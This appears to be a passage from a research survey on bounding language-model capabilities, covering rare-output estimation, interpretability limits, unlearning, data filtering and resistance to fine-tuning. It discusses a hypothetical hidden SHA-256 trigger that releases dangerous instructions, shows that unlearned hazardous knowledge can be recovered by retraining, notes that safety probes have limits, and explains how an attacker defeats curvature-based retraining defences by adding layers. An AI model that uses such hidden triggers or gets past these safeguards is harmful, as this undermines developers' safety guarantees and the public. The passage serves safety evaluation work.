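Random sampling is little use when this probability is very small. If 65,536 random prompts produce no unwanted output, we can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 1 in 22,000, but it could be one in a million or zero. Wu and Hilton tried to do better with the same number of runs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and tried to estimate how often a model chose a particular next token, which it did for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts. To learn the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts for each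 model and distribution.

One approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a new distribution that makes the target output more likely, then corrects for the change. Suppose the new distribution makes every triggering prompt 100,000 times as likely, and a tenth of the prompts drawn from it trigger the target. Each triggering prompt is given a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimated probability of the target under the original distribution is 1/10 × 1/100,000, or one in a million.

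The other approach, which does not need to find a triggering prompt, uses the vector that represents the text just before the model scores the possible next tokens. Wu and Hilton split this vector into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

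The two approaches tend to err in opposite directions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt for the rarest targets and so estimates zero. Methods that treat parts of the vector as independent mainly overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. An estimate of zero is the more dangerous error for an upper bound.

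Later work at the Alignment Research Center calculates such probabilities without running the network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. The method tracks the average of each value, how the values vary together and, for more accuracy, further statistics that measure how far the distribution differs from a bell curve.

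Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks with random weights and layers 256 values wide. The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many samples would usually have included no case. They also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling once the network is wide enough.

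The proof concerns the average error over networks with random weights, so it guarantees nothing about any one network. Training gives weights a structure that the method ignores. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks, or to networks designed to defeat it, would require a record of how the weights were produced, which an inspector with only the weights file would not have.

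Even an accurate estimate is weaker than a proof of absence, because it depends on the distribution of prompts, and people who want the output will not choose their prompts at random. With random prompts, an output that appears for one prompt in a billion has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a billion uses. If the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the output is almost certain to appear in that many uses.

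Wu and Hilton discuss a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen number, but the probability that a random text does so is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2^256. Suppose someone builds this function into a network that prints dangerous instructions only when the prompt's SHA-256 value equals a certain number. The correct estimate for random prompts would be practically zero, yet anyone who knew the right prompt could get the instructions every time.

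## Can interpretability show that knowledge or a skill is missing?

Verifiers and probability estimates deal with a network's outputs. An inspector can instead look inside the network for something a task requires, such as a stored fact or a way of carrying digits, and treat its absence as evidence that the network cannot do the task. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers in this field mostly examine activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input.

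Researchers use probes to test for one chosen property, dictionaries to list everything a network represents, and circuits to describe how its parts work together. Like a failed test, a negative result from any of these methods is strong evidence that knowledge or a skill is missing only if the method would probably have found it had it been there.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a network that adds 20-digit numbers represents the carry into the tenth column. The inspector runs the network on thousands of sums, records the activation vector h at one layer and one token, and labels each vector 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't. A linear probe learns a weight vector w and a bias b, and predicts a carry when w·h + b > 0. If the probe is right on new sums much more often than chance,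 the activations contain information about the carry.

If the probe does no better than chance, the information may still be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A linear probe is a perceptron, so it cannot compute XOR. Suppose two entries of h are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and there is a carry when exactly one of them is 1. The activations then determine the carry completely, but logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, would predict a 50% chance of a carry every time. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) says the failure may mean only that a linear probe cannot recover the structure well. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence of absence, because it covers only linear decoding at the point where the researcher took the activations.

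A more flexible probe could read the XOR. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that such probes can reveal information that linear ones miss, but warns that a very powerful probe may succeed by doing the computation itself. In the example, the activations may also contain the digits of both numbers, so a large probe could learn to add them. Researchers therefore tend to prefer simple probes, which rarely give this kind of false positive.

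An inspector trying to show that something is missing should worry more about false negatives, and so should prefer powerful probes. When a simple probe fails to find a skill, that means little, because the network may still have it. But a powerful probe would nearly always succeed, whether or not the network had the skill. This is because a network that can repeat its prompt must keep the prompt's content somewhere in its activations, and a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property that is computable from the input.

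Probes are more useful for random facts. Suppose we want to know whether a network has memorised the birth dates of a list of invented people. A name gives no clue to a randomly chosen date, so a probe trained on half the people cannot predict the dates of the other half unless the network's activations encode them. If a powerful probe with plenty of training examples failed at every layer, that would be fair evidence that the network had not memorised the dates.

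Inspectors also lose information when they summarise activations before probing them. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tests whether a network's choice of experts helps predict if its answer is correct. It summarises these choices as a few entropies and acknowledges that a null result for the entropies would not rule out information in the full record of choices. It also proves that a probe can improve when given extra inputs that contain nothing new, just because they put the old information in a form the probe can use.

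### What the partition theory adds

Mahran's theory also covers probes. Let φ(s) be the activations that input s produces, and let the probe p be a function of those activations. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, then φ(s₁) and φ(s₂) must differ, because p cannot give two results for the same activations. So a probe can prove that a network separates two inputs.

A probe can give the same output for two inputs that the network represents differently. For example, if the representations are φ(s₁) = (1, 0) and φ(s₂) = (1, 1), a probe that reads only the first entry outputs 1 for both. Mahran concludes that a probe can prove the absence of a distinction only where it loses no information from the representation it reads. Where the probe gives different activations the same output, the network may or may not distinguish the inputs.

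Most probes discard much of the information in the activations they read. Gemma 3 1B represents each token with 1,152 values, and a linear probe reduces them to one weighted sum. Two vectors can differ along 1,151 independent directions and still produce the same sum.

Someone who has the weights can avoid this loss by comparing the complete activations. If two prompts produce identical activations everywhere that later steps can read, the network merges them. This would prove absence, but it will rarely apply to a language model that can repeat its prompt.

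### Dictionaries and what they miss

To use a probe, an inspector has to decide in advance what to look for. A dictionary of features is an attempt to list everything at once. Anthropic built one for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector as

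h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m·d_m

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are fixed directions, and the f's are the strengths of the features, all but a few of which are zero for any one input. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If no label relates to carrying digits, an inspector might conclude that the network does not represent carries.

That conclusion depends on how many of the network's features the dictionary contains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) measured this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. If an inspector initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has a certain feature, failing to find it in a dictionary that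 contains 8% of the real features lowers that chance only to 48%.

The standard scores would not have revealed the problem. Korznikov and colleagues also built dictionaries for real activations, fixing either the directions or the activation patterns at random values. These dictionaries did almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a probing test (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

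Even a dictionary that explains nearly 100% of the variance can miss a lot. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in some models a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction gets most of its score from it. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the content probably is.

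These dictionaries were also unstable. When Delisle and Tan trained a second one on the same model, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in the first had no match in the second. Removing the dominant direction before training largely fixed this. In the affected models, the share of top features shared by two runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error in reconstructing the remaining content also fell, but by at most a third. A better method can therefore make dictionaries repeatable and still leave much of a model unexplained.

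### Circuits

Anthropic (2025) describes features as building blocks and circuits as the processes by which they interact to produce an output. A well-known example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads work together. The first head marks each token with the token before it. When a word reappears, the second head uses these marks to find what followed it the first time, and copies that. If "Anna Petrova" occurs early in a text, the circuit predicts "Petrova" after the next "Anna". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, these two heads implement in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from the prompt.

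To find a circuit for a capability, researchers usually collect questions that test it and look for a part of the network that reproduces the model's performance on them. The result depends on the questions. Researchers may find no circuit because the questions don't bring out the skill. Even when they find a circuit that accounts for every answer, the network may contain others that can do the task.

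Claims of absence need more than this, and the extra work can be extremely hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation various questions about circuits require. They worked with multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up the feed-forward parts of a transformer, and treated any set of neurons as a possible circuit. Their main results include:

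| Question | For known inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can some small set of neurons produce the behaviour alone? | NP-complete | probably harder still |
| Would removing some small set change the behaviour? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Would copying a few activations from another input produce the behaviour? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set that overlaps every circuit for the behaviour? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
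| Does the behaviour survive the removal of any few neurons from a given group? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
| Which circuit produces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without? | efficient | unknown |
| Which neurons respond to one list of inputs but not to another? | efficient | unknown |

The hard questions remain hard for shallow networks, and many are hard to answer even approximately. Removing neurons from a given group is an exception. If the group has only 10 neurons, an inspector can try all 1,024 combinations on a known input, though the number of combinations doubles with each extra neuron.

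The second-to-last question in the table is easy because an inspector can delete neurons one at a time. The full network produces the behaviour and an empty one does not, so some deletion must stop the behaviour, and the neurons left just before that deletion form the required circuit. This circuit may contain many useless neurons, and the rest of the network may contain another circuit that works equally well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which also remove components one at a time, often find circuits of this kind. This would explain why a circuit can match a model on test questions and fail on others.

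Establishing an upper bound requires answering the hard questions. For example, an inspector can claim that disabling a circuit removed a skill only if they know that no other circuit can take over. The hardness results describe the worst case, so a particular trained network could be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

### Single neurons are clearer than expected

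In late 2026, several researchers argued that dictionaries had been unnecessary. A neuron in a transformer's feed-forward part computes one number from a token's vector, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result back to the token's vector. Earlier studies had found most neurons unintelligible. In one small language model from 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could interpret it. Many researchers concluded that superposition had mixed unrelated concepts in each neuron.

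Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this explanation in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

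Two teams reported related results in November. One paper, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron responds both to a computer program called John the Ripper and to the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. The paper also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a fact can be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

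In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire measured how much of a model such descriptions capture. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of expert-neuron activations at each pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, its loss rose by just 2.9%. They also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values another model had predicted from short written descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

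These results make neurons a more promising place to look for evidence that a skill is present, but they still leave a lot unexplained for someone trying to prove that it is missing. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% of them would be 40,000 to 80,000. The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested failed to repair 27% of the repairable damage. Even a 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, and losing a rare skill would hardly change that average. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and losing it makes the loss on that token ten times as high, the average rises by less than 0.01%.

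There is also more to explain in a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both measurements concern how many neurons matter at once, so they do not test Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job.

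That estimate also depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to a coherent set of inputs without playing just one causal role in the network, so it can pass one test of having "one meaning" and fail another. Neurons also aren't always the best units for explaining a network. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave less complete explanations than the main directions of variation across many neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks the neurons of a typical transformer don't mix features in this way, but the vectors passing between its layers do. If so, an inspector who understood every neuron would still have to untangle those vectors.

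### Knowledge that looked absent

The neuron studies have refuted some claims that a model lacks certain knowledge. Unlearning is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and developers usually check the result with a test. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

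*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that some of the study's 23 models scored close to 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, which is what guessing would achieve. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

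This is strong evidence that those 14 models have the knowledge. For the other nine, it shows only that another method failed to find it.

### Would a complete account of every neuron be enough?

If researchers closed all these gaps and had a correct description of every neuron, the descriptions would help a great deal in showing that knowledge is missing. A random fact that the network can recall has to be somewhere in its weights. If facts are readable, as Shone and Dunlap suggest, an inspector who had read everything could say with some confidence that a given password was not there. One fact can involve many neurons, so the inspector would have to consider them jointly, but would at least know what to look for.

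Skills are different because a network can combine parts it already has in new ways. A network with neurons for multiplying digits, adding and carrying, but none for multiplying 20-digit numbers, could still multiply such numbers by writing out the steps. The Llama 4 model from the earlier experiment only had to look up rules in a table to run any program, given an outside string for memory. An inspector who read a description of that lookup skill would not find the programs in it.

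There are also too many combinations of neurons to check. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and a skill may depend on hundreds of neurons across many layers. An exact description of all the neurons and their connections would determine everything the network does, but the weights already do that. The inspector would still have to prove something about every prompt, which is the problem described in the previous section. A short description is easier to understand because it leaves out details, but a proof of absence has to account for those details.

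Descriptions may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes testing the descriptions on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a serious objection to using the descriptions to set upper bounds, because someone trying to draw out a hidden skill is likely to use unusual prompts.

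A complete account of how a neural network works may not come soon. On December 3, Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they do not write down. A tool that finds some problems is valuable for such work even if it misses others.

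### The best case for evidence of absence

Interpretability can still support a claim that knowledge or a skill is missing when the network is small. Gross and colleagues understood a one-layer transformer well enough to derive proofs from their explanation, although the part they could not explain weakened the proofs. Cammarata describes a much larger success with InceptionV1, an image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls it the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands.

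A network may have a skill even if it has no neuron dedicated to it. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. A small network without a neuron for convertibles can evidently still recognise them as cars, and it may be able to tell them from other cars by combining several neurons.

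Another good case is a skill that needs a specific component. If copying names from earlier in the text required an induction circuit, an inspector could search for one. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers with four heads each, which makes 5,200 pairs of heads in different layers, few enough for a computer to check them all. The inspector would also need good reason to think that the skill cannot work any other way, which is harder to establish. If the only reason is that every network studied so far uses an induction circuit for this skill, the result is just an empirical limit. A theorem about the architecture would be stronger, but few theorems apply to networks of realistic depth.

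For large models, the most realistic evidence comes from several methods that agree. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some skill, and that each of three methods would detect it 70% of the time. If one method finds nothing, the chance falls to 23%. If all three find nothing, the chance is 2.6% if their errors are independent, but still 23% if they always miss the same cases.

It is hard to find methods whose errors are independent. Mahran proves that adding an observer lets a group distinguish more only if the new observer separates two inputs that all the others treat as the same. Ten linear probes that read the same direction are therefore no better than one. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are not fully independent either, since both rely on concepts being directions in activation space and could miss a skill stored in some other form. An inspector would do better to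 combine one of them with a method that does not make this assumption, such as switching off neurons or trying to train the skill back in.

No combination of methods can cover every case, because under standard cryptographic assumptions there are hidden functions that no efficient inspector can detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) derives a limit of this kind for trained probes.

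## How much further training would undo a limit?

When an inspector cannot prove that a network lacks a skill, they can still ask how far the network is from having it. One way to find out is to train the network until it succeeds and record what that took. The inspector can measure this distance in training examples, operations or bits of information, and these measures can differ enormously. Suppose a developer encrypts some of a model's weights with a 256-bit key, and the model cannot do a task without those weights. The distance in bits is only 256. Someone with the key can restore the skill quickly, but anyone else might have to try about 2^255 keys.

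### Measuring the distance in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the distance formally. Let θ be the weights, T a task and δ the target score. The distance is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : the score of P with access to θ is at least δ }

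The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so the definition puts all three on one scale. C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model. The difference between the two lengths is how much information the weights contain about the task.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs to improve three open models that had gone through only the first stage of pretraining. The models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. Most of this ability clearly came from pretraining, since the best score they could reach with a 7-billion-parameter model was 67.6% after pretraining but only 1.1% from random weights.

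The last few points of a benchmark score can require a far larger program than the first few. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score.

No method can compute the shortest program in general, so every measured length is an upper bound on the distance, and someone may later find a shorter program. An inspector needs a lower bound to show that a model is far from a dangerous skill.

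### What a small update can carry

There are only 2^k possible k-bit updates, so a k-bit update can add at most k bits of information to the weights. For example, a 208-bit update could not teach a model three random 16-character passwords, which carry about 105 bits each. If the shortest program for a task has K bits, and a model masters the task after a k-bit update, then the weights already contained roughly K − k of those bits, which is most of them when k is much smaller than K.

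The argument fails for skills with short descriptions. Wei's network used 321 parameters to multiply very long numbers, which is about 10,000 bits at 32 bits per parameter. An update of that size could contain a complete method of multiplication, so if a model could multiply after the update, that would not show that it already contained one.

The argument also leaves out the work of finding the update. A trainer may need thousands of practice problems to find the right 208 bits, and only the final bits count towards the distance.

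### How few parameters are enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compared training a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters with fine-tuning the whole model. If a model scores 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, training that raises its score to 50% recovers half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

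*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) used even smaller updates on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters. The method adds a combination of fixed matrices to each weight matrix and trains only the coefficients, which all the weight matrices can share. Training 13 of these 16-bit coefficients, 26 bytes in total, with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. Training 120 coefficients raised it to 95%.

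The size of that gain depends on the starting score. Elsewhere in the paper, a table gives the same model 88.2% before training and 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15. The starting score in that table comes from another study, as does the result for full fine-tuning. The table also covers harder problems, and there the evidence is more convincing:

| Trained parameters | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks | Share of the gap recovered |
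|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

A method for reading and solving English word problems could hardly fit into 208 bits, so the model must have had nearly all of it beforehand. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training changed only the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. These results are all for mathematics, and other subjects may behave differently.

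The training method mattered too. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate worked solutions, training 13 parameters raised its score on GSM8K to only 83%. They think this is because imitation forces the model to learn irrelevant details of each solution, while a reward depends only on the answer. An inspector who had tried only imitation would have overestimated how much the model had to change to do well. In their experiments, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to their best performance, which suggests that small updates will achieve more as models grow.

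### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its training data. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits. They add up these bits over the n training examples, scoring each one before the model trains on it. They then subtract the bits that the fully trained model would need for n new examples:

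EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n·L_test

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the answer y_i to question x_i, θ_{i−1} denotes the weights after the first i − 1 examples, and L_test is the trained model's average ℓ on new examples.

Suppose a model trains on 100 yes-or-no questions. If it guesses on the first 10 and then answers with certainty, it needs 10 bits for the training questions and none for new ones, so its EDL is 10 bits. If it guesses on the first 90 instead, its EDL is 90 bits. If the answers are random, it needs about 100 bits for the training questions and about 100 for the same number of new ones, so its EDL is zero however long it trains.

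A low EDL together with a large improvement suggests that training elicited a skill the model already had. *Bits That Count* tested this idea on several families of models and found that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example was enough to elicit the skill.

Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can have a large effect. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. Learning that the answer is "yes" identifies the right rule and removes 10 bits of uncertainty. This is consistent with the counting limit, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits to encode. However, the model must already be able to apply the rule.

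A high EDL is weaker evidence because EDL depends on the training algorithm. An inefficient algorithm can produce a high EDL even when the model already had the skill.

### Removing knowledge after training

Developers who want a model to lack some knowledge can keep it out of the training data or remove it after training, by unlearning. Deeb and Roger raised doubts about unlearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). A good test is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and see whether others come back. If they do, and the retraining data gives no clue to them, they must have survived in the weights.

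More recent methods have not solved the problem. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested nine of them on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted how many training steps the model took to score above 60% on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark of biology knowledge related to biological threats. At the highest training speed they tried, the averages ranged from 20 to 66 steps.

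An unmodified copy of Llama took 10 training steps to rise from 48% to above 60%. Part of the gain therefore probably came from learning how to answer such questions, so the step counts do not measure recovered knowledge alone.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents that might contain hazardous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents and caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly disabled those safeguards, but it did not make the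 filtered models better at biology.

The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Some later safeguards blocked the models from using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such passages together.

Rosati and colleagues got a much less reassuring result, with one of these filtered models passing 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps at the highest training speed. It lasted longer than any of the unlearned models, but far short of 10,000 steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the papers used different training settings and measures of success. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they used versions of the test that are harder to game. Even so, the gap shows how much an estimated distance can depend on who does the training and what they count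 as success.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to improve on filtering whole documents by filtering out individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These figures compare pretraining runs and do not measure how much fine-tuning would undo the filtering. Filtering was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

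Another approach, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), confines unwanted knowledge to particular parts of the network so that developers can remove it. Relearning the removed knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as relearning it after strict data filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

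| Method | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made undoing the filtering take about 20 times as much further training at this size, but only 3 times as much for models a tenth as large. Even 2.09 million tokens, though, is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion these models had originally trained on.

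Document filtering seems far weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, where training on 305 million tokens did not undo it. This is probably because the two papers measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning the particular facts that a test covers.

Filtering the training data provides evidence that inspecting the weights does not. If a fact was not in the training data and nothing else in the data implies it, the model cannot know it except by luck. For random facts, we can also prove a minimum size for the update needed to learn them. A model that has never seen a list of 10,000 random 256-bit keys needs an update of about 2.56 million bits, equivalent to 160,000 16-bit parameters, to learn it. But anyone who has the list can supply those bits with a short training run, or paste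 the keys into the prompt. The minimum update size therefore protects only against people who do not have the information, and most hazardous knowledge that a filter removes from public text is available to someone.

The inspector also needs a trustworthy record of the training data, and filters miss some of what they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from occasional phrases in those documents.

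### Estimating a ceiling by training

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They let the biology version browse the web and trained the cybersecurity version on hacking competitions.

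Both versions performed worse than OpenAI o3, which was itself below the level OpenAI calls "High" capability in these fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might increase biological capabilities slightly. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached "High", even when trained with OpenAI's own advanced systems. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

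This is much better evidence than a failed test of the original model, because the testers tried to train the missing skills in, as a capable attacker would. But they measured only the most that one team achieved with its data, time and methods. That is a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve, and treating it as an upper bound assumes that nobody else will do much better.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says that comparing testers' labour and skills with other people's is part of judging whether the testers' efforts bound what those people could elicit. In 2025, OpenAI would have compared well with almost any attacker. But the gpt-oss weights are permanently public, and training methods keep improving. Distillation alone can make a model more capable, as it did for the Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned, and anyone can now train gpt-oss on the outputs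 of models that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. The limit OpenAI found is therefore empirical. OpenAI could repeat the study with newer methods, but it could not recall the weights if the result were worse.

### Making weights slow to retrain

Some researchers have tried to make published weights hard to retrain, whatever knowledge they contain. Rosati and colleagues studied how far this can go.

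Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Where the loss curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so the sharpest curve limits the step size for all the weights. Take a toy network with weights a, b and c and the loss

½(ab − t)² + ½(c − s)²

where t and s are the targets. With a and b both equal to 1, and t close to 1, the greatest curvature is about 2. A step size of 0.5 then halves the error in c at every step. Now suppose a developer changes a to 0.001 and b to 1,000. Their product is the same, so the network behaves as before, but the greatest curvature is now about a million. The step size has to stay below about two millionths. At one millionth, halving the error in c takes about 690,000 steps.

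Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, does something similar to real networks. It multiplies the largest factors by which some weight matrices stretch their inputs, and inserts extra layers that cancel the change. After this treatment, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on ordinary benchmarks as before. When the multiplier was large enough, attempts to retrain the model on knowledge it had unlearned made it break down instead of relearning it.

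They then proved that an attacker can get around such protection by making the network bigger. Let M be the largest stretching factor in a network with n layers. By adding at most (k − 1)·n layers and spreading the stretching across them, an attacker can reduce the largest factor to M^(1/k). If M is a million, tripling the number of layers reduces the largest factor to 100.

The size of the network an attacker needs grows much more slowly than the multiplier. In a test on a small language model, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took a network about 4 times as large as the protected one, and undoing a multiplier of 10 million took one about 10 times as large.

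The theorem covers methods that slow training by increasing curvature. Under the paper's assumptions, only changes to the weight matrices can increase curvature without limit, so all such methods have this weakness. They can still prevent someone from removing a safeguard by accident, and they may deter an attacker with little skill or money. The theorem does not undermine data filtering in the same way, because adding layers doesn't supply facts that the model never learned.

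### Limits that fine-tuning leaves in place

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number, their precision or the order of the network's operations. Any limit that applies to every possible setting of the weights therefore still holds after fine-tuning. For example, the 13 trained numbers in Morris and colleagues' experiment can be merged into the existing weight matrices, which leaves a network of the same size and shape.

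Further training doesn't change the storage limit, the serial depth of a forward pass or the number of operations per token, and the theorems about composing functions still apply.

Further training can undo limits that depend on particular values of the weights, such as those proved by a verifier or inferred from an interpretability study that found no sign of a skill. It can also undo empirical limits based on training compute.

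Even the limits from size and architecture hold only if the trainer leaves the architecture unchanged. The attacker in Rosati and colleagues' theorem adds layers, which increases both the amount the network can store and its serial depth. Only a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can prevent such changes.

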